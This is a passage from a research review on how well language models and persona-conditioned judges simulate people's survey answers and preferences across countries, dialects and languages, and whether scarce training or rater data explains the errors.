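For all four models, the part explained by personal traits was larger in countries with lower GDP per capita, fewer people online, more income inequality and a lower score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The leftover part was also larger in poorer and less connected countries for GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemma, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku it was largely unrelated to any of these indicators. Claude's error was therefore linked to a country's poverty mainly through the traits of its residents.

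Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the country pattern partly to scarce training data, but the models' tendency to give similar predictions for every country could also produce it. After adjustment for personal traits, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. They were too high for countries such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, and too low for Mexico, Colombia and Peru.

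When a model gives similar answers for every country, which country it predicts worst depends on what those answers are. Suppose everyone in one country answers 5 and everyone in another answers 8. A model that always predicts 7 is off by two points in the first country and one in the second, while a model that always predicts 6 is off by one and two. The real results are similar. GPT-4o mini, Llama and Claude gave average predictions of 6.9 to 7.3, and their errors, after adjustment for personal traits, were largest in Ethiopia. Gemma's average was lower, at 6.0, and its errors were smallest in Iraq and largest in Mexico.

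The researchers told Claude in one sentence that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe then moved closer to the real answers, though a gap remained. As a side effect, its predictions for countries elsewhere also changed.

### The experiment with invented facts

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also propose that models make errors because they treat similar wording as similar meaning. Education, for example, often appears in text alongside success, and three of the four models overestimated its effect on life satisfaction.

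To test this, the researchers wrote fake papers linking life satisfaction to facts that could have no established connection with it. In one set, people who listened to unicorn voices every day were more satisfied, and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. The researchers gave the models these papers, then had them predict the satisfaction of people whose profiles mentioned either one of these two facts or one of five intermediate facts that weren't in the papers, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

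The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed gradually along the list. The trend reversed when the papers linked higher satisfaction to the other fact, and there was no trend when the papers were on unrelated subjects. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

This shows that models extend a finding to facts described in similar words. It doesn't show that they are wrong to do so, since someone who believed the unicorn paper might reasonably expect other mythical voices to have a similar effect. The experiment supports a possible cause of the models' errors about education, but not of their larger errors in poor countries, because it didn't compare countries.

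### Countries that break the pattern

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found higher individual-level accuracy for several poorer countries than for the United States. The study used six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. This table gives results for its most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B that Ziaei had trained on other questions from the survey. The last column compares the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of people's answers.

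| Country | Exact matches | Share of real spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 28% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |
| Germany | 56.9% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 87% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |

Nigeria ranks above the US on exact matches but last on spread. This can happen when a model gives nearly everyone the most common answer. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. That was the most common answer overall, but Kenyans' average was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always. The UK survey didn't include this question, so the UK's scores aren't fully comparable with the others.

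Other exceptions depend on the subject. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested seven models and found the closest match for the US, Chile and Northern Ireland and the worst for Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Chile's high rank doesn't fit a simple ordering by wealth or use of English. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, however, list Myanmar with Canada and Germany among the countries whose life satisfaction the models represented accurately.

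Even within Europe, the ranking of countries changes with the measure of accuracy. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 30 countries in the European Social Survey with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen, the correlation between a country's real and simulated averages across 42 questions ranged from 0.69 in Bulgaria to 0.91 in Finland. When Wang measured the average size of the error instead, several Western European countries moved into the less accurate group.

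The ranking changes again for predictions of individual residents. Switzerland scored 0.91 on Wang's first measure, but the average correlation between real and simulated answers within the country was only 0.014. Israel scored 0.75 on the first measure and had the highest within-country correlation of all 30 countries, at only 0.077. More than half of all pairs of countries rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

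### What a correlation across countries can't separate

Scarce training data would make models less accurate for poor countries, but so would several other factors that vary with wealth. People's opinions are related to their country's wealth. In Wang's study, a simple calculation from each country's region and GDP per capita predicted national averages better than either language model did. A model whose default answers resemble those of people in rich countries would therefore be less accurate for poor countries, even if it were trained on equal amounts of text about both.

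Statistical controls help only a little when richer countries also tend to have more training text. If wealth and the amount of text have a correlation of 0.85 across 59 countries, estimating the effect of one while holding the other constant is about as imprecise as it would be with 16 countries in which the two were unrelated. Separating the two effects depends on exceptions, such as rich countries with little text and poor countries with a lot.

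Survey quality can also create a gap. Canada had 4,018 respondents in Jian and colleagues' data, while Iraq had 1,200. Even a perfect prediction of a population's views will differ from a sample by chance. On a question with four options, this difference lowers measured accuracy by roughly 0.04 for a group of 15 respondents, but only 0.01 for a group of 45. Sample size would therefore explain only a small part of the gaps of 0.10 to 0.14, and less in larger groups. But larger samples don't correct for dishonest answers, which may be more common where criticising the government is dangerous.

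Translation is another possible cause. People outside English-speaking countries mostly answered in local languages, while the models usually read the questions in English. If a translated answer option sounds stronger or weaker than the English one, the model can look wrong about people's views when it was answering a slightly different question.

A wider spread of opinion within a country can also raise or lower its score, depending on the measure. Jian and colleagues found no consistent link between accuracy and variation within countries, but they measured only how much demographic groups, such as young women and old men, differed from one another. Their test therefore couldn't detect how much people within each group disagreed.

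### A fairer comparison

Wang's study avoids some of these problems. It used 685 people from each country. National averages from two random halves of the human sample typically correlated at 0.98, so sampling noise explains little of the models' error.

It also shows that a misread answer scale could be mistaken for ignorance of a country. When the prompt gave only a range of numbers, Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On ten of those, the numbers ran in the opposite direction to the question, so that a low number meant strong agreement, for example. In a follow-up test on 22 questions, Wang labeled the two ends of the scale in words. Including the country's name then improved predictions on most of the questions where it had previously made them worse.

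A fair comparison would use samples of equal size from each country, with the same mix of ages, incomes and education levels. It would use fully labelled scales and questions on which people in each country were about equally divided, and would test each model both in English and in the language the respondents used. Each country would also need its own self-consistency ceiling for individuals, because Wang's 0.98 applies only to national averages.

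The comparison should also include how much naming the country in the persona improves the simulation. Across the whole set of countries, Wang found that adding the country's name to a persona with only gender and age raised the typical correlation between real and simulated national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding further facts about the person brought no consistent improvement. Reporting the gain separately for each country would show where the name adds useful information and where it mostly adds a stereotype.

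Even this design would show only that some countries remain harder to simulate. To test whether scarce text is the reason, researchers would have to change the amount of text about a country while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Chinese-built models

The evidence so far doesn't show that Chinese-built models do better on China and worse on the US than other models, as they would if models did best on the countries where they were built. Five of the nine models in Jian and colleagues' study came from China, but the advantage for richer countries appeared across model families and was clearest in GLM-4, a Chinese model. In Wang's study, Chinese-built Qwen and US-built Llama did poorly on nearly the same European countries, with a correlation of 0.97 on one measure and 0.76 on the other.

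Czolgowski and Iyasele directly tested whether models simulate people from their home country best, using a US, a Polish and a Chinese model. They asked each model how important God was in the lives of people from the US, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland. No model did best on its home country. The largest average error, 3.9 steps on a ten-point scale, came from the Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, on Chinese people. This is weak evidence that Chinese models are bad at simulating Chinese people in general, because the comparison used a single question and Qwen3 was by far the smallest of the three models.

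Ziaei did find that most of the instruction-tuned models kept much less of the real spread of opinion for non-Western countries than for Western ones, with gaps of 0.20 to 0.43 in the share kept. Qwen3.5 9B was more even across countries, with a gap of at most 0.08, but before any training on the survey it also had the lowest accuracy of the 11 models, at 38.4%.

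## Language and dialect: what has been tested and what has not

No published study appears to break down by language how often a persona-conditioned judge agrees with real users. PRISM can't provide this breakdown because it is almost entirely in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers mentioning model judges in a large archive of language research, but only 33 used such judges in multilingual settings or on languages with little training data. The nearest evidence comes from simulated customers, judges without personas, and survey answers.

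### Real and simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of an online shop. It measured how customers behaved and whether an AI agent completed their tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. It did not measure which of two answers customers preferred. GPT-4o played the shop's agent, which had to make exactly the right changes to the order, and also played the simulated customers.

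The real customers in the United States described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American English, and were grouped into three age bands. Those in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except African American English speakers aged 55 or over, who numbered 22. Everyone wrote in English and attempted four of 18 tasks.

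The researchers sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels, according to whether the agent had succeeded with the simulated customer in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with real people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the real attempts at that level. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in 60% of runs. These two levels therefore had gaps of about 31 and 21 points. Overall, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 points.

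| Participants | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| African American English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
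| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, calibration error was 20.3 points for speakers of African American English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The gap in the agent's success between the two dialects grew with age, from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest. The gap in calibration error was 6 points in both the youngest and oldest groups and 10 in the middle group. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

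The simulated customer had no persona, so every group's results were compared with the same simulation, and the differences in error come entirely from the real participants. These differences show that a generic simulated customer is a worse stand-in for some groups, but not that a model would fail if told to imitate a speaker of African American English.

Some of the error is due to chance. A group of 40 provides about 27 attempts per level, so even a perfect simulator would have an error of four or five points. Five runs are also too few to measure a task's difficulty well, since a task that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five and being placed in the 0% level. But these problems affect both dialect groups about equally, so they don't explain the 8.6-point gap between them.

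The cause of that gap is less clear. Dialect and race overlap completely in the US sample, so the study can't separate them. With speakers of African American English, the agent more often took the right action but got the details wrong (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%), which could mean it misunderstood them. But when the researchers read 45 failed conversations with real customers from across the study, they blamed the customer alone for 62% and the agent alone for 24%. Some participants may have misread the task.

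The researchers also tried giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from each country. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Even the improvement for India is doubtful, because simulated success rose from 50.0% to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% measured with real Indian participants. The researchers also re-sorted the tasks by difficulty after changing the prompt, so the errors before and after aren't strictly comparable.

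Telling the simulated customer to be less polite helped more groups. Without that instruction, simulated customers used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 39% of their messages, twice as often as real customers. The instruction reduced the error by 4 to 6 points for India, Kenya and speakers of African American English, but increased it by 1 to 2 points for Nigeria and speakers of Standard American English. A person's writing style may matter as much to a simulator's accuracy as where they come from.

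### Dialect in preference judgments

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested preference judgments directly, but without personas. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompt and both answers in African American English. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better answer a higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17, by 4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12.

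The answers were labeled "better" or "worse" before they were rewritten. Some labels came from human raters, and others from the assumption that a stronger model writes better answers. The study did not ask speakers of African American English which of the rewritten answers they preferred. It therefore shows that dialect makes these models less reliable, but it does not show that they mispredict what speakers of the dialect want.

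The software's wording may also have contributed to the lower scores. All 17 models scored the standard versions of answers above the versions machine-rewritten in African American English. When Mire and colleagues used matching texts written by people, nine models scored the African American English version higher and six scored it lower. Those texts were mostly tweets rather than answers to a prompt, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

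### The same answers in another language

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar test with Chinese. A model translated 419 instructions, each with a better and a worse answer, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges, again without personas, chose between the answers in every version. The table shows their accuracy, with half credit for ties, and how often translation into Chinese changed the verdict.

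| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts changed by Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |

Much of the change in verdicts may be general instability. Reversing the order of the two answers in English changed 13.6% of Claude's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek's. The 3 to 6 point loss in accuracy is better evidence that language matters, although translation errors could account for some of it.

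When Yin showed the judges the same answer in English and Chinese, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they didn't simply favour English.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether five judges gave the same verdict on the same answer in different languages, using up to 18 languages per task and 25 in all. They report an average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.3, with lower agreement for languages with little training data, such as Telugu.

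That figure understates the judges' consistency. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge should have accepted nearly all of them, and kappa can be very low when almost every verdict is the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had a much higher kappa of 0.54 on a set of summaries, but its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time.

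Consistency across languages may also be the wrong goal for a personalized judge. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) describes a method that makes judges more consistent by drawing on their verdicts in several languages. That makes sense for checking whether an answer is correct, but a user might prefer a casual reply in English and a formal one in Japanese. A judge that gave the same verdict in both languages would then be wrong in one of them.

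In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) gave four models personas of real Wikipedia editors and had them imitate those editors in German, English, Spanish, French and Italian discussions. The researchers compared the tone and purpose of the models' comments with those of the real editors as a group, and found only small differences between languages. All five languages have plenty of training data, so the result may not extend to Hindi or Swahili. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a simulation of Czech voters, cites a European Parliament study in which demographic personas worked poorly and unevenly across countries and languages.

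### The Community Alignment data

Data already exist for a direct test of whether these judges' accuracy varies by language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a participant picked the best of four chatbot answers. Of the comparisons, 66% are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

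The four non-English languages average about 38,500 comparisons each. Each person made about 65 comparisons, so the correction for clustering matters much more than it did for PRISM. With the same assumed correlation of 0.2, the 38,500 are equivalent to about 2,800 independent comparisons, still twice the roughly 1,370 needed to detect a five-point gap between two languages.

Zhang and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge in all five languages, but for a different task. The judge chose which of two answers better fitted a value, such as traditional over secular, and its choices matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and value. Recognising a traditional answer is useful for a personalized judge, but these results don't show whether the judge can predict who would prefer that answer.

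Later work has left much of the multilingual data unused for this purpose. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 26,521 English conversations, about half from India and half from the United States. *PLURAL* (2026) used the Indian and Brazilian data to compare training datasets, not to test a judge.

India is the most useful country for a first test because its participants used both English and Hindi. Comparing Indian and American participants who wrote in English would keep language constant while nationality varied. Comparing Indians who wrote in Hindi with those who wrote in English would keep nationality constant while language varied, but these two groups may also differ in education, region and income.

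### Three effects that studies often merge

A result such as "the judge is less accurate for Brazilians" could reflect any of three things:

- **The language of the conversation:** the judge may misread a Portuguese question or its answers.
- **The language of the persona prompt:** the judge may respond differently to the same description and instructions in Portuguese.
- **The nationality named in the persona:** the word "Brazilian" may supply useful information or a stereotype.

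The best evidence on separating the effect of nationality from that of language comes from an old model and survey answers. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin, 2024) had GPT-3.5 imitate 7,286 people from 14 European countries and Israel who had read a news article and rated their reactions. It tested whether GPT-3.5 could predict which countries reacted more or less strongly than average. With English prompts, GPT-3.5 was right 70% of the time when the persona included the country and 51% of the time, about chance, when it didn't.

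Translating the prompts into each country's main language removed that advantage, even though the prompts still named the country. Using any one of 12 languages for every country worked well, so translation wasn't the main problem. Assigning each country a random language did about as badly as using its main language. Each language seems to have shifted GPT-3.5's answers in its own way, and when every country had its own language, those shifts looked like differences between countries.

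*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the survey answers of 20 newer models with those of Chinese and American people, varying language and nationality separately. On moral questions from the World Values Survey, using the participants' language raised the similarity score by 0.042, and naming their nationality raised it by 0.038. Both gains were much smaller than the models' general tilt towards American answers, which was 0.30 on the same scale.

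Translation alone helped less in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), which compared four recent models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries. When the models were asked in plain English, the distance between their answers and people's was 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that distance.

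| Model | Local language only | "I am from this country" | "Answer as if you are from this country" | "How would someone from this country answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction about another person worked best for three of the models and no worse for Claude. This is encouraging for judges of chat answers, since Dong and colleagues also asked their judge to predict what a user would prefer. But the prompts that named a country were also in the local language, so the table can't show whether naming Egypt would work better in an English prompt than in an Arabic one.

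None of these three studies separates the first two effects, because a survey has no conversation to judge. The question and the persona were always in the same language. A developer could easily use a different language for each, for example by keeping an English persona prompt for a chatbot whose users write in Portuguese.

### An experiment that would separate them

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used survey questions to test every country's persona in each of the study's 20 languages. A test of chat preferences could extend this design with bilingual people, such as Spanish–English speakers in Mexico and the United States.

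Each participant would choose between the same pairs of chatbot answers in both languages, some weeks apart, and half would start in Spanish. Translators would check that the translation hadn't made any answer better or worse. Participants would also repeat some pairs in the same language to give a self-consistency ceiling for each language.

The judge would then predict every choice under 12 conditions. The conversation and the persona prompt would each be in Spanish or English, and the persona would name the person's real country, the other country or none.

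Researchers would measure the effect of the conversation's language by comparing the judge's shortfall in Spanish with its shortfall in English. Raw agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because people may be less consistent in one language. The other two effects are simpler to measure, since changing the persona prompt doesn't change what the person chose. Naming the wrong country would show whether the judge uses real information about Mexico or just changes its verdicts whenever the prompt names a nationality.

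Testing two persona prompts on the same choices also takes less data. If switching the prompt's language changed whether the judge was right on 12% of choices, about 375 independent choices would be enough to detect a five-point change in agreement, compared with about 1,370 per group when the groups contain different people.

A hypothetical example shows why these changes should be tested separately. Suppose the judge agrees with Mexican participants 66% of the time when everything is in English and the persona names no country. A Spanish conversation lowers agreement by five points, a Spanish persona prompt lowers it by two, and naming Mexico raises it by four. Making all three changes at once would give 63% agreement. Naming Mexico helped, but someone who saw only the combined result might conclude that the judge misunderstands Mexicans. A developer with Spanish-speaking users could reach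 65% by naming Mexico and keeping the persona prompt in English.

Bilingual people may not be typical of people who speak only Spanish, so the researchers should repeat the test with Spanish-only speakers. The conversation would then have to stay in Spanish, but the researchers could still vary the persona's nationality and the language of the persona prompt.

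## Whether the worst-predicted people are those missing from the training data

The Arab countries whose residents models simulate worst also have little text in web crawls. That fits the common explanation that models predict people badly when the training data contains little text from them. For most other badly predicted groups, no one seems to have published a count of how much text they contributed. Judges also do badly on some groups that are unlikely to be scarce in the training data, such as women and people with graduate degrees.

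A group can be underrepresented in the training data because its members wrote little of the pretraining text or because few of them rated answers for the preference-tuning data. A model trained on little text by a group's members could still learn about the group from what others wrote. For example, it could learn a great deal about Iraq from American newspapers.

### The text that models learn from

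Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and publishes the copies. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below shows the ratio of the two shares.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
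|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Common Crawl has about 20 times as many pages per speaker in German as in Arabic. English made up 41.06% of an early 2026 crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), which warns that language-detection software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to help correct this.

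Training data can include more pages in a language without including more of its speakers' opinions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 5.3% of the Arabic pages in FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web text in languages other than English. In several languages with little text, the share was 5% to 18%. A model trained on more state media pages would learn what governments publish, which may differ from what people tell a survey.

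Developers then discard most of what they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text and pages without English. These filters removed 84.6% of the documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

A small model then scored each remaining page for quality. The team had trained it to tell ordinary web text from good examples, which were instructions, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. High-scoring pages could appear several times in the final data. In one published illustration, the team discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. The team's previous model, Olmo 2, used only the top 10% of an already filtered web collection, according to *OLMo-Detect*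 (2026).

The Olmo 3 team also chose the mix of topics that gave small test models the best benchmark scores, which greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The final data are 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents and 6.9% code, with small amounts of other material.

These choices favour people who write explanatory English about technical subjects. A sermon or a forum thread about benefit claims would probably score lower than a programming tutorial. But the team sorted pages by topic and quality, not by who wrote them, so the published figures don't show how much text by poor or devout people the team kept.

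Filters can also affect languages differently. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes keeping only the top-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in 20 languages with plenty of text, including Arabic, and a random selection of documents in the others. Even before this filtering, 1.26% of FineWeb-2's documents were in Standard Arabic, compared with 13.26% in Russian.

### Who supplies the preferences

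Much less information is public about raters. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that OpenAI reported the demographics of the raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. These raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most later human-written preference datasets did not include rater demographics, and Meta kept the preference data for Llama 2 Chat private.

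Two later research datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include details about their raters, but they don't show who rated answers for the commercial models that often serve as judges.

Some developers now use few human raters or none. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data include 125,000 pairs in which a fixed rule decided which answer was better, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 that cover longer conversations. For such a model, we can't directly say which groups are scarce among raters. Any human preferences in GPT-4.1's judgments came indirectly, from whoever supplied OpenAI's training data.

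People can also be missing from the prompts in preference data. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection associated with the Arena website. Of these, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. One was in Arabic, whereas a proportional sample would have had about 31. Language is only a rough guide to who the users were, since many people write to chatbots in a second language.

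### Training data and the opinions models express

Evidence that models reflect some groups better than others predates most persona-conditioned judges. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models' survey answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch between models and groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers prompted models to answer as a particular group. People aged 65 or over and widowed people were among the groups the models reflected poorly.

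Later studies only partly support the finding about older people. The base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were generally closest to the oldest raters, but they should match older people badly if older people were simply missing from pretraining text. On international survey questions, the worst-predicted age group changed with the topic.

Santurkar and colleagues also confirmed that some models tuned on human feedback leaned left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the same lean in the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models classify each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

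Between 2% and 6% of documents had a political lean. Among those, the pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In Olmo 3's tuning data, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 for the example answers and 4.5 to 1 for the preference pairs. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real ratios may be higher.

The researchers then measured support for eight policies, such as more social welfare and tighter migration rules, in both the documents and the models' answers. The correlation between a model's answers and its own data averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.91 to 0.92 before tuning.

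The correlation is high, but it is based on only eight policies, and the pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Falcon's answers might therefore match Olmo's data nearly as well as its own, so it is hard to tell whether a model's particular data shaped its opinions. Ceron and colleagues describe the result as an association. The result also concerns the opinions models express by default, and a model that leans left may still predict conservatives well when its prompt describes the person it is imitating. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's ideology, its answers showed almost no partisan bias.

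### What tuning changed

Ryan, Held and Yang compared nine models at different stages of training, including Llama 2 and Mistral, to see how tuning affected the way they handle different countries and dialects. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and scored how closely each model's answers matched each country's. The table shows how many points closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries.

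| Country compared with the US | Base Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model's answers were closer to Nigerians' opinions than to Americans', and tuning reversed this. The other models showed similar trends, but the gaps between the US and Germany or Australia didn't change significantly. These models answered without a persona, so the study measured whose opinions they reflected by default.

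Tuning also improved accuracy most for speakers of American English. The researchers gave models transcripts of a guessing game and asked them to name the secret word. In one case, training Mistral on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. The gap between dialects grew from about one point to as many as 17. Before tuning, however, the models got only 5% to 8% of the words right, too few for much of a gap to show.

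Most of that change came from the example answers, and far less from the later preference stage. A shortage of Indian or Nigerian raters is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The people or models that wrote the examples may matter more.

The study also tested the Starling reward model, and the results suggest that a reward model can favour American views without transferring them to the chatbot it is used to tune. The researchers had the reward model score countries as answers to 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking correlated at 0.85 with Americans' ratings of countries in a 2023 Gallup poll, although its training preferences came from GPT-4. But the chatbot tuned with it ranked countries much as its base model did.

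Jian and colleagues later tested preference tuning with personas from 59 countries. They trained five models further on public comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled by either humans or GPT. Most of the tuned versions were no more accurate than before, and for most, accuracy was no more even across countries. Human labels usually preserved accuracy better than GPT labels. But they didn't vary where the human raters came from, so the experiment can't show whether adding Jordanian raters would help predict Jordanians.

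### Matching the groups to the data

The table lists the badly predicted groups alongside what is known about the data. "Not counted" means the studies above give no figure, and any judgment beside it is an inference.

| Group | Evidence that models predict them badly | Scarce in pretraining text? | Scarce among raters? | Evidence that scarcity is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq | Fairly strong, from surveys | Yes, judging by language | Probably | Weak, but direct |
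| Black Americans | Fairly strong, from ratings of offensive text | Not counted | Unknown | None |
| Americans with little schooling | Fairly strong, from surveys | Not counted, but likely | Unknown | None |
| People with low incomes | Fairly strong, from surveys | Not counted, but likely | Unknown | Weak |
| Older people | Mixed | Not counted | Unknown | Weak |
| Regular worshippers in the US | Mixed, from surveys | Not counted, but unlikely | Unknown | None |
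| Strong conservatives | Depends on the measure | Right-leaning text is scarcer | Unknown | None |
| Strong liberals | Depends on the measure | Left-leaning text is more common | Unknown | Points the other way |
| Women | Weak, from ratings of offensive text | Not counted, but unlikely | Unknown | Points the other way |
| People with graduate degrees | Weak, from text ratings | Not counted, but unlikely | Unknown | Points the other way |

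A shortage of training data doesn't explain the results for women well. Occhipinti and colleagues' models matched women's and men's ratings about equally well until the prompt told tuned models to rate offensive comments as a woman. If the models had read too little writing by women, they should have matched women's ratings worse even without that instruction.

People with graduate degrees are even less likely to be missing from the training data. They probably wrote most of the academic documents that make up about an eighth of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and many of the technical web pages. Yet giving the tuned models a graduate persona lowered their average score.

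Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people who regularly attended religious services, and for those who rarely or never did, than for those in between. Scarcity in the training data would explain this only if both groups were scarce and the middle group was not. But regular worshippers are common in the United States, and Ceron and colleagues found Christianity among the main topics of right-leaning documents.

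The twins matched people at both political extremes less well than moderates, even though left-leaning text is more common than right-leaning text. People with strong views also probably write more about politics than moderates do. Ceron and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning documents without measuring how strongly each leaned, so their data can't show how much text comes from either extreme. Compression towards typical answers explains the errors at both extremes more simply than missing training data does.

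### Rival explanations

Some groups may be hard to predict because their members disagree with one another. If so, judges should make the most errors about individuals in divided groups and do better at predicting a group's overall spread of answers. Studies of offensive text partly fit this explanation, since disagreement among the human raters predicted a model's agreement with them better than demographics did. But it doesn't fit Iraq, which should be easy to predict because almost everyone there trusts their family completely, yet GLM-4 predicted that fewer than half do.

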